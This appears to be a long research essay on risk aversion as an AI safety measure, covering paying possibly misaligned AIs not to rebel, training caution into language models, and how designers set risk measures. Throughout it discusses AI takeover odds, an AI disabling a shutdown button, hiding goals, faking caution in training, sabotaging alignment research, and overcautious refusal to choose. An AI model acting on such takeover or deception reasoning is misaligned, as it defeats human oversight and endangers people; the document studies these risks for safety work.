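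Thorstad also mentions risk aversion as one way to stop an agent from sacrificing people for gains elsewhere. This could help when the agent is pursuing a large gain, but risk aversion can also give an agent that is trying to protect human power a reason to make such sacrifices.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument that the theorems were meant to support. He counts an option as giving an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If the range expands in every direction, an agent with almost any goals will choose that option and accept some small risk to get it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if people had destroyed it.

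The argument assumes expected utility, so it covers the entropic measure but not VaR or CVaR. It must also account for how the agent survives. In Heitzig and Potham's metric, an agent that survives by disabling the destroy button takes a bit of choice from people, so doing nothing afterward does not give the same result.

Most real options open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney finds that power is often a poor predictor of what an agent with unknown final goals will choose. It is a better predictor when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Caution also restrains such an agent least, because its attempt to take control is unlikely to fail.

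## Risk aversion about the agent's own resources, and whether it can be trained

An agent that is cautious about human power may take decisions away from people to protect them. Forethought's proposal, which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published in June 2026, instead applies caution to the agent's own wealth. It is a fallback in case an AI turns out to be misaligned. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, has little to lose by rebelling if its developers would shut it down or modify it as soon as they noticed. Paying it to cooperate, and letting it spend most of the money as it chooses, gives it a reason not to rebel.

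A risk-neutral AI would demand far too large a share of resources in return for cooperating with people. Suppose it believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning all the universe's resources, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to give it resources if it cooperates. It would cooperate only if promised more than 0.50/0.51, or about 98%, of the universe's resources. An AI for which extra resources quickly lose value would settle for much less.

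### The price of cooperation

Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw). Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and a larger a means more caution. This is the exponential form of the entropic measure, applied to money. With a = 0.01, the payment needed in the example follows in four steps:

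1. A failed rebellion leaves the AI with $0 and a utility of 0. A successful one brings so much wealth that utility is almost 1. Rebelling therefore has an expected utility of 0.5.
2. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving x dollars, so its expected utility is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. Cooperating is better if this is more than 0.5, so e^(−0.01x) must be below 1/51.
4. The payment must therefore be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought gives the figure as $394.

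In general, if the AI puts the chance of payment at q and the chance of a successful takeover at s, the payment must be more than (1/a) × ln(q/(q − s)). The table applies this formula with s = 50%.

| Chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50.01% | $852 |
| 50% | No amount is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is worth as much as a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying every running copy of the AI, because copies may not care about one another's income. It also recommends paying far more than the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them.

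An AI with a = 0.000001 is 10,000 times less cautious and needs 10,000 times as much, about $3.94 million or $1,000 a day. Even this could be affordable, since a day's work by a superintelligent AI would be worth much more. Developers would therefore not have to hit a precise value of a.

They could still aim for too much risk aversion. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. With a = 0.1, $10 gives the AI most of the possible utility, so stealing scores 0.63 and cooperating 0.51. The AI switches to stealing when a is about 0.07, seven times the value in Forethought's main example.

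### When payment stops working

With a = 0.01, a rebellion with a one-in-a-million chance of failure is worth no more than a certain $1,382, however large the prize. The obstacle is whether the AI trusts people to pay. If it considers a successful takeover more likely than payment, no amount is enough. An AI that is 99% sure of winning would have to be more than 99% sure that people would pay.

Forethought accepts this limit but replies that weaker AIs will come first, and that even a very powerful AI goes through earlier stages of training when it's less sure of success. Developers could pay these AIs to reveal their real goals or to help align later systems.

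If developers test an AI with fake opportunities to rebel, it has to suspect that any real one is a trap, which lowers its estimate of the chance that rebellion would succeed. But fake offers of payment lower its trust in real offers. Forethought therefore suggests building a long record of actual payments, never using certain channels for fake offers, and perhaps setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfill AIs' reasonable requests.

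### Caution about wealth and caution about human power

Forethought's approach does not require a measure of human power, a list of possible goals or a model of how people behave. Trainers can check a choice between two sums of money with arithmetic. The AI does not have to care about people either, because it cooperates out of self-interest.

The protection is narrower for the same reason. An agent that is cautious about its own wealth is deterred from attempting a takeover only by the chance of failure. If a takeover would leave people with 0 bits of power, an agent that values human power counts a successful takeover as the disaster, so a better chance of success makes the attempt less attractive. Paying the agent also doesn't address gradual disempowerment, which involves no rebellion.

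An AI that is cautious only about its wealth has no reason to decline the original gamble, but payment could give it one. Forethought gives the example of hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Payment could also encourage caution. For example, people could offer an AI with a = 0.01 about $386.50 if humans end up with 10 bits of power, $390 if humans end up with 12, and nothing if humans end up with 0. The AI would then rank actions exactly as the entropic measure with ρ = 1 does, so it would decline the gamble.

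However, this scheme again requires a measure of human power. It also depends on people being able to withhold the money after a disaster, when they might no longer be able to stop the AI from taking it.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion

One alternative is constant relative risk aversion, under which an agent's caution depends on the share of its wealth at stake. Square-root utility, for example, has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can always tempt the AI. In the example with a 51% chance of payment, an AI with square-root utility and no other wealth would want about 96% of the universe as payment. More cautious versions have an upper limit but give $0 a utility of minus infinity, so the AI can't compare two options that might both leave it with nothing.

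Such an AI also takes larger risks as it gets richer. With square-root utility, it prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100 if it has no money, but prefers the coin flip if it already has $1,000. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 values the flip at $38 whatever its wealth, so it takes the $40 either way. Forethought sees this consistency as a practical advantage in training, because trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how rich the AI considers itself.

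Rank-dependent utility can be bounded too, but it violates the independence axiom, so a series of individually attractive trades could leave the AI worse off. A capable AI might notice this and revise its preferences. CARA agents maximize expected utility, so they do not have this problem.

CARA preferences also hold up against the argument that risks average out over many bets. With a = 0.01, an AI declines a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. It also declines a series of 100 such flips, although the series has less than a 2% chance of losing money. Many other cautious agents would accept the series, and many copies of one of those agents might all agree to take risks that each would decline alone. Forethought concludes that an AI would probably keep CARA preferences after thinking about them, but that does not show that training can produce them.

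### Objections to paying for cooperation

Besides the risk that a cautious AI might take over to prevent a catastrophe, critics in online discussions of the proposal worried that a cautious, misaligned AI might behave well until takeover was almost certain to succeed. A bolder AI might try too early and fail, which would alert people to the danger. Thornley replied that a bold AI would only try if it had a real chance of succeeding, and that the evidence from a failed attempt might be ambiguous. With a cautious AI, anyone could run a safer test by giving it money to donate to a particular charity and checking whether it spent the money on something else.

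One critic answered that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal. This is probably true, but relying on failed takeovers also means risking a successful one.

Another objection is that other people or AIs could outbid the developers. Forethought replies that a CARA agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If it sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and a 50% chance of getting the whole universe from someone else, it chooses the developers' offer. This defense works only while the agent finds the developers' offers more credible. If it trusted someone else more, the developers could not win it back with a larger offer.

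Payment may also fail to produce good work when people cannot judge its quality. An AI could hand in alignment research that looks sound but contains a flaw that helps it take over later. Forethought suggests paying once people can evaluate the work. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633. Audits and debates between AIs could help in the meantime. These incentives can be imperfect, as long as good work gives the AI a better chance of payment than its combined chance of taking over or being paid for bad work.

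Critics also doubted that developers would want to use an AI that had admitted its misalignment. They might instead keep retraining it until it stopped accepting deals, which could select for AIs that hide their goals. Paying the AI does not solve this problem, because the problem comes from the developers' incentives.

Finally, an AI might only pretend to be risk-averse during training. Forethought considers this less likely than an AI pretending to have a more complicated goal. Its scheme can tolerate a misaligned goal if the AI pursues it cautiously, so many possible results of training would be acceptable. An AI may also learn caution quickly, perhaps before it understands its situation well enough to deceive anyone. In one experiment Forethought cites, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. But Forethought acknowledges that the training might not change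 an AI that already has ambitious goals and is hiding them.

### Training on small gambles

Forethought suggests two ways to train with real money. In one, Resource Lottery Training, an AI chooses between options such as a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Trainers reward the choice that fits the desired utility function, then run the lottery and let the AI spend what it wins.

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning adds payments to ordinary training tasks. The trainer sets each payment so that the AI's utility from money rises in proportion to its reward. For example, with a = 0.01, a reward of 1 might bring $69 and a reward of 1.5 might bring $139. The behavior with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected utility from money. However, an AI that cared only about reward would behave the same way, so good results in training would not show that the AI had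 learned to be cautious about money.

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles, then offered it a choice between a safer option, labeled "cooperate", and a riskier one with an astronomically large prize.

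| Training method | How it works | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | As above, with some questions where the best options are tied | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers alter the model's internal activity while it answers | 39% |

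Caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, and the effects appeared in four other models from three families. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to score other models' reasoning. It preferred risk-averse reasoning to risk-neutral or excessively cautious alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons, so recognizing the right degree of caution was much easier than applying it.

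A 70% rate is a large improvement, but it would still protect poorly against rebellion. If an AI had an independent 30% chance of rebelling at each opportunity, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities. Zhang and colleagues do not consider the methods consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe.

### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's general character. They wrote 12 "constitutions", short lists of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The constitutions differed in how many worked examples they included, whether they traced the utility curve, and whether they described a character or gave procedures to follow.

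For each constitution, the teacher was a copy of the model with that constitution in its prompt. The student, which had no constitution in its prompt, answered open-ended questions about jobs, budgets and research plans. Training then moved the student's word choices toward those to which the teacher assigned high probability. None of the questions resembled the numerical gambles in the later tests.

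Dhoot and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for those tests. In one question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second is worth about $665,000 more on average, but a CARA agent with a = 0.01 chooses the first. At these stakes, such an agent in effect picks the option with the smaller chance of losing everything, so a model could answer correctly by following that rule without having learned the utility function.

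The table gives the share of choices that matched the CARA target before and after training with the most successful constitution for each model.

| Model | Money | GPU hours | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 54% | 37% → 54% | 39% → 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% → 39% | 29% → 43% | 28% → 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 86% | 19% → 75% | 16% → 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 91% | 23% → 81% | 15% → 15% |

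The two Gemma models learned the character far better than the two Qwen models, although all four followed it well when it was in the prompt. The amount of training mattered most, and the Gemma models changed little until they had trained on more than about two million tokens of their own answers. Describing a character worked better than giving procedures. For Gemma-4-31B, with no examples or utility curve, the rates on money gambles were 83% with a described character and 56% with procedures.

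Caution carried over well from money to GPU hours (time on AI chips) but poorly to lives saved. The constitutions may be partly responsible, because they limit the model's caution to its own resources and call for it to respect users' attitudes to risk. In one case, supervised fine-tuning on worked answers had a larger effect on choices about lives, raising Gemma-4-12B's rate from 16% to 52%.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format of the questions. They placed the decision inside a longer document, required the model to act through a software tool, described probabilities in words, or asked the model to divide a budget. The next table compares character training with three of Zhang and colleagues' methods, using results averaged over these four formats.

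| Model | Character training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 55% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95% | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77% | 85% | 83% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75% | 63% | 83% | 51% |

On the Qwen models, character training was clearly better. When asked to divide a budget, the Qwen models with supervised fine-tuning put all of it into the gamble more than 90% of the time, usually in a very short answer. They seem to have learned the format of the training questions more than the preference behind them. But on the Gemma models, tie training beat character training. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because it uses the best of 12 constitutions but one run of each of the other methods.

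The character-trained version of Gemma-4-31B averaged 75%, but it failed seriously on one format. It scored 100% on the other three and 0% on the budget questions, where it refused to put anything into the gamble. It also rejected every favorable bet in a separate test of whether models still accept good risks. In another set of questions, testing for excessive caution, the share of overcautious choices rose from 18% to 38.5%. The same error leads Forethought's overly cautious AI to steal $10. With supervised fine-tuning, the same model made overcautious choices only 3.5% of the time.

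### A preference for immediate reward

Character training also made all four models more likely, on average, to choose an immediate reward over a larger later one. Qwen3.8-27B did so 33% of the time before training and 68% to 78% afterward, depending on the constitution. For Gemma-4-31B, the rate rose from 7% to between 12% and 52%. Other traits, including power-seeking, changed less or in different directions across models.

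Dhoot and colleagues also used a control constitution, about someone who looks after a small town's mineral collection, to separate the effect of the content from that of the training method. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's preference for immediate reward to 53%, so the training method accounts for part of the change in that model. The control had almost no effect on the Gemma models.

An AI's impatience matters for the payment argument because most of its pay would come in the future. An impatient AI would need a higher wage and might prefer a small theft today to years of salary. But impatience could also make it less interested in a takeover that would take years to benefit it.

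### How cautious language models already are

Ordinary training can make models more cautious even if nobody intends it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically increased their risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The caution persisted despite prompts meant to counter it, and it also affected the models' economic forecasts.

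Newer models are nevertheless less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and estimated each model's certainty equivalent for the coin flip. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. GPT-4.1's figure is about 38% of the prize, the same share as a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would have for a $100 coin flip.

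Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the change to newer models relying more on expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often made the same numerical comparison regardless of the payoff or any legal or moral constraints. An agent that treated human power this way would take the original gamble.

The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was more risk-averse and responded more to context. Its answers were also the least stable. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, but made no difference for the three other leading models tested. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable, but its figures show the opposite.) Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. More capable models therefore don't automatically become risk-neutral, but neither the Opus models nor the others have the moderate,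 consistent caution that Forethought wants.

The benchmark uses only bets with equal chances of a good and a bad result. Mikaelson and colleagues note that very small chances of an extreme outcome, which matter most for safety, need separate study. They also caution that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict whether it will take risks as an agent, for instance by violating safety rules.

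None of these experiments gave a model a real choice that could affect human power. The "cooperate" and "rebel" options were only labels for sums of money. The questions about lives saved came closest to involving human interests, and character training had little effect on the answers in three of the four models.

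## Choosing how cautious the agent should be, and as a goal or a limit

Even if training could give an agent any degree of caution, someone would still have to choose the degree. Too little caution exposes people to lasting disempowerment, while too much deprives them of almost certain gains and doesn't always make them safer.

### What caution costs

Suppose the sure alternative to the original gamble is 7 bits instead of 10. People can then have 128 options for certain or a 99% chance of 4,096. An agent with ρ = 1 still takes the sure outcome, because it values the gamble at only 6.6 bits. An agent with ρ = 2 would choose even a sure 4 bits, or 16 options, over the gamble.

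Caution can also deny many people a gain in order to protect a few. Suppose 1,000 towns of equal size could each adopt a program that raises every resident from 10 bits to 12 but has an independent 0.1% chance of permanently leaving that town's residents with 0. If all the towns adopt it, on average 999 quadruple their residents' options and one falls to 0 bits. An agent with ξ = ρ = 1 refuses the program everywhere, which is defensible but withholds the gain from 999 towns to protect one.

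Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, accepts a wide range of attitudes to risk as reasonable but considers some too cautious. In her example, a successful career in music is worth ten times as much as one in law, and it would be unreasonable to choose law if success in music were 98% likely. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person could give the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, but not much more, which rules out judging options by their worst case alone.

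The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to Buchak's limit. If utility equals bits, this function values the gamble at 11.7 bits, so the agent takes it. The agent would decline only if the chance of disempowerment were above 7%, whereas an agent using the entropic measure with ρ = 1 declines at about a hundredth of that risk. The entropic measure can still be reasonable, because Buchak's weights apply to utility, and a designer may think that the last few bits matter far more than the rest. But the designer then has to justify such strong caution by how bad disempowerment is, because a reasonable dislike of risk isn't enough.

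Extreme caution can also paralyze an agent when every action carries some risk. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of leaving people with 0 bits and otherwise leaves them with 10. Another has a 1.0002% chance of the same disaster and otherwise leaves them with 20. With ρ = 2, the agent picks the first, giving up a thousandfold increase in options to avoid an extra risk of two in a million. No real model could reliably estimate a difference that small, so the agent might keep investigating instead of acting while the 1% danger remained.

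### When the present course is dangerous too

So far, the option of keeping has nearly always guaranteed 10 bits. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people have any such guaranteed option. They argue that people can begin to lose influence before AI takes over a kind of work, because firms and workers who expect the takeover stop investing in the skills involved, which makes it more likely. They also argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not stop this process. An agent that does nothing leaves the danger in place.

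Suppose the present course also carries some risk of permanently reducing people to 0 bits, and the gamble would replace that risk with its own 1% chance of the same outcome. The table shows how large the present course's risk must be before the agent gambles, and how the agent values each option if that risk is, for illustration, 5%.

| Measure | Agent gambles if the present danger is above | Value of keeping at 5% danger | Value of the gamble |
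|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0% (it always gambles) | 9.5 bits | 11.9 bits |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.2% | 0 bits | 9.6 bits |
| Entropic, ρ = 1 | 0.93% | 4.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Entropic, ρ = 2 | Just under 1% | 2.2 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Worst case | Never (it is indifferent) | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When keeping the present course was safe, an agent with ρ = 1 accepted the 12-bit gamble only if the chance of disempowerment was below one in 1,365. If the present course carries a 5% chance of disempowerment, the same agent accepts the gamble when its chance of disempowerment is up to about one in 20. Raising ρ to 2 hardly changes this limit, because with either value the agent mainly compares one chance of disempowerment with the other. The estimate of the present course's risk therefore matters much more than the exact value of ρ.

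If the gamble instead leaves the existing danger in place and adds its own, the agent's limit for the added risk is again one in 1,365, however large the existing danger is. This follows from the independence axiom, since both options share the same chance of the same disaster. An existing danger therefore justifies taking a larger risk only if the action reduces that danger.

An agent could easily misjudge the danger. If the true danger is 0.1% but the agent estimates it at 2%, then with ρ = 1 it takes the gamble and makes disempowerment ten times as likely. The same error could lead it to take control of people's decisions to protect them.

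### Human power as a limit on another task

The risk measure can be the agent's objective, or it can limit what the agent may do while pursuing something else, such as running a factory. An agent that treats human power only as a limit has no reason to increase that power beyond what the limit requires, so it has less reason to take decisions away from people. But it will take as much risk as the limit allows if that helps with its task.

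Heitzig and Potham suggest that an agent could assist the person it works for within a limit that prevents long-term human power from falling. With the signs reversed, their equation 34 allows an action in state s if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the expected total penalty from the next state s′ onward. The right side is the total penalty if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. With η = ρ = 1, γ = 0.99 and one person at 10 bits, the right side is about 0.098. If the gamble takes effect at once and lasts forever, the left side is 1.02, so the agent is not allowed to take it.

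Because the condition compares actions with constant power, there may be no way to meet it when constant power is unattainable. With these settings, if people face an unavoidable chance of permanent disempowerment above about one in 100,000 a year, no action meets the condition, even one that otherwise gives them unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham warn that limits of this kind might be impossible to satisfy.

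The right side of the formula also assumes an endless future, whereas the framework's models end. In a 100-step model, the agent could permanently lower people's power by 0.66 bits and still meet the condition, because the left side adds up fewer penalties. A designer can correct this by using the same number of steps on both sides.

Another weakness is that the baseline moves. If people's power falls from 10 bits to 5, the agent has to protect only 5 bits from then on. For a 2-bit gain, it may accept a one-in-42 chance of disempowerment instead of one in 1,365. Fixing the baseline at its starting level avoids this, but after a large outside shock there may be no action that meets the limit.

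Two other kinds of limit are common in engineering and finance. A chance constraint sets a maximum probability of falling below some level, for example a 2% chance of ending up with less than 5 bits. This amounts to a minimum for VaR, so it treats 4.9 bits and 0 bits alike. A CVaR constraint sets a minimum for the average of the worst cases, so it matters how bad those cases are.

| Limit | Safe 10 bits | Original gamble | 10 bits with a 5% danger |
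|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 2% chance of less than 5 bits | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| CVaR at 5% of at least 9 bits | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Equation 34 | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

An agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% declines the gamble when it can keep a safe 10 bits. An agent that only has to keep CVaR above 9 bits is allowed to take it, and will if that helps its task even slightly. Limits also create sharp boundaries. Under the 2% limit, the agent may run a 1.9% risk for a trivial benefit but not a 2.1% risk for an enormous one. Buchak discusses this criticism in connection with the precautionary principle, the rule that we should take precautions whenever we can't rule out serious harm.

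### When no action meets the limit

Suppose the limit is a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, and the present course carries a 5% chance and the gamble 1%. The limit rules out both. If the agent is programmed to do nothing in such cases, the present course continues, even though it is more dangerous than the gamble.

The designer could instead tell the agent to break the limit by as little as possible. The agent would then gamble, which is the safer choice here. But whenever every option breaks the limit, the limit becomes the agent's objective, and a cautious agent again has reasons to take control. The designer could also subtract a penalty from the task's reward for each violation. The agent would then always have an option it can choose, but if the reward has no upper bound, a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

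A relative limit could require that an action be no more dangerous than doing nothing. This is easier to meet, but the agent can influence the comparison. If people come to depend on its help, doing nothing becomes dangerous, and the limit then allows more dangerous actions. The designer could instead compare the action with a world in which people had never switched the agent on, but that world becomes harder to estimate as time passes.

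The agent could also ask people to decide, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. This seems the best fallback when there is time, because it keeps the choice with the people whose power is at stake. A designer still needs a rule for emergencies when nobody can answer.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly restricts. In their example, two people agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the better one. One takes the chance and the other books the worse restaurant. An assistant making the reservation should know its user's attitude to risk.

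This reasoning doesn't extend to a gamble with everyone's power, because a bold user or developer would be risking other people's future. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents can expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability, which encourages caution about ordinary harms. Liability is a weaker deterrent against permanent disempowerment, because people might then have no courts or markets with which to punish anyone.

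Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For instance, a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without repairing them, but doesn't need permission to repair them and arrive late.

Her main application is climate policy, where both options carry some risk of disaster. Unrestricted emissions have a 5% chance of causing drastic warming and otherwise benefit everyone by 500 units. Limiting emissions reduces the chance to 1% but gives up the benefit. Drastic warming makes future people 10,000 units worse off and present people 1,000 units worse off.

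| Group and attitude | Unrestricted emissions | Limited emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, expected value | −25 | −100 |
| Future people, r(p) = p^2.5 | −764 | −248 |
| Present people, r(p) = p^2.5 | 320 | −25 |

Future people prefer limits on emissions only if they are cautious. Buchak concludes that we should assume they are cautious and limit emissions, because we don't know their attitudes to risk and they bear most of the harm. The cautious choice here is to change what we are doing, so a cautious default for an AI agent need not mean inaction.

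Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds this default too strict, because it would forbid a risk if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would reject it. He would give cautious attitudes extra weight without letting them decide alone, and only when someone might come to harm. In his example, a climber leads a group of eight who are roped together, and a fall would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would turn back. The leader can't consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

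Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the same intuition by a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. This duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Their explanation seems better for AI agents, because disempowerment is a serious harm and an agent can more easily ask people whether they accept a particular risk than infer a risk function for all of humanity.

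Future people can't consent, and their attitudes to risk may depend on what we do. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, with an uncertain life, or a different child later, with a secure one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favors the choice the parent didn't make. If the parent should follow the attitudes of those affected, either choice is therefore wrong.

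The agent's choice can also depend on whether it applies caution to each person's prospects or to the total. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), in which Pettigrew answers a critic, describes two cautious people, Asa and Bea, who can each have 2 units for sure. Alternatively, one will get 5 units and the other none, depending on a stock index. Both prefer the sure 2 units, but the alternative always gives a higher total (5 rather than 4), so an agent that maximizes the total overrules them both. Pettigrew accepts this result. In his view, the agent must be able to justify to them the attitude to risk it uses, but not necessarily the resulting choice.

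Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) that respecting people's attitudes to risk means evaluating each person's prospects before combining the evaluations. But he finds that this method fails when a choice affects who will exist, because a person who exists in only some outcomes has no risk-weighted expected welfare to evaluate.

Heitzig and Potham combine people first and apply uncertainty aversion afterward, but their aversion to inequality avoids the conflict in this case. If the units are bits and ξ = 1, the sure option has an aggregate power of 1 bit and the alternative has −0.04, so the agent chooses the sure option, as Asa and Bea would. With ξ = η = ρ = 1, a fixed population and the same discount factor for everyone, the ranking is always the same whether the agent combines people first or applies uncertainty aversion first.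 However, this assigns everyone the same attitude to risk, whatever their own may be.

### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses risk-weighted utility to challenge longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. He grants that a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one, with probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. He values them at 10^19 and −10^19 units of welfare, respectively. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance and a value close to zero, and a modestly good future has the remaining probability.

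Reducing the chance of extinction is the best option under expected value. With r(p) = p^1.5, a moderate degree of caution, the miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, although it is much less likely. Survival then has negative value overall, so supporting a peaceful end to humanity becomes the better option. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. He says many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermists' account of value or their consequentialism, and leaves open what we should conclude.

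Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that caution would be a reason to work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If both options reduce the chance of misery equally, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that a peaceful, voluntary extinction is possible. Realistic attempts would involve things like war, which could make a miserable future more likely.

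Pettigrew considers a related change to his model, in which both kinds of charity also improve the odds of happiness if humanity survives. With an exponent of 1.5, a small improvement in those odds makes preventing extinction better again. With 1.7, the odds of the happy future against the miserable one must improve nearly tenfold before that happens. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the exact degree of caution.

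Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another odd result. Suppose all civilizations have a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so a cautious agent prefers extinction, which is worth 0. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has a 50% chance of gaining the ability to prevent the same gamble on a second planet. Waiting seems to offer an even chance of −2 or 0, yet the theory values it at −15.5. An agent using the entropic measure would avoid this mistake, because that measure satisfies independence, so the value of such a mixture lies between the values of its parts.

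An objective based on human power avoids the argument for extinction as long as it scores no future below extinction.

### What the designer has to fix

Before an agent can decide whether to take the gamble, its designer must choose the quantity it is cautious about, the horizon, the risk measure, the measure's parameter and the baseline. Suppose an agent applies the entropic measure with ρ = 1 to one person's power after one year. The present course leaves the person 10 bits of power but carries a 0.1% chance of permanent disempowerment each year. The original gamble would replace that yearly risk with a one-time 1% chance. This agent stays on the present course. Each row of the table changes only one of these settings.

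| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The agent's own wealth, which neither option affects | No preference |
| Horizon | Ten years instead of one | Gamble |
| Measure | VaR at 5% | Gamble |
| Parameter | ρ = 0.5 | Gamble |
| Baseline | A 1% yearly danger instead of 0.1% | Gamble |

The designer can choose the first four settings, but the danger on the present course is a fact that someone has to estimate. People should be able to inspect and correct that estimate separately from the agent's other predictions, because an agent that overstates the danger will take large risks even with a high ρ.
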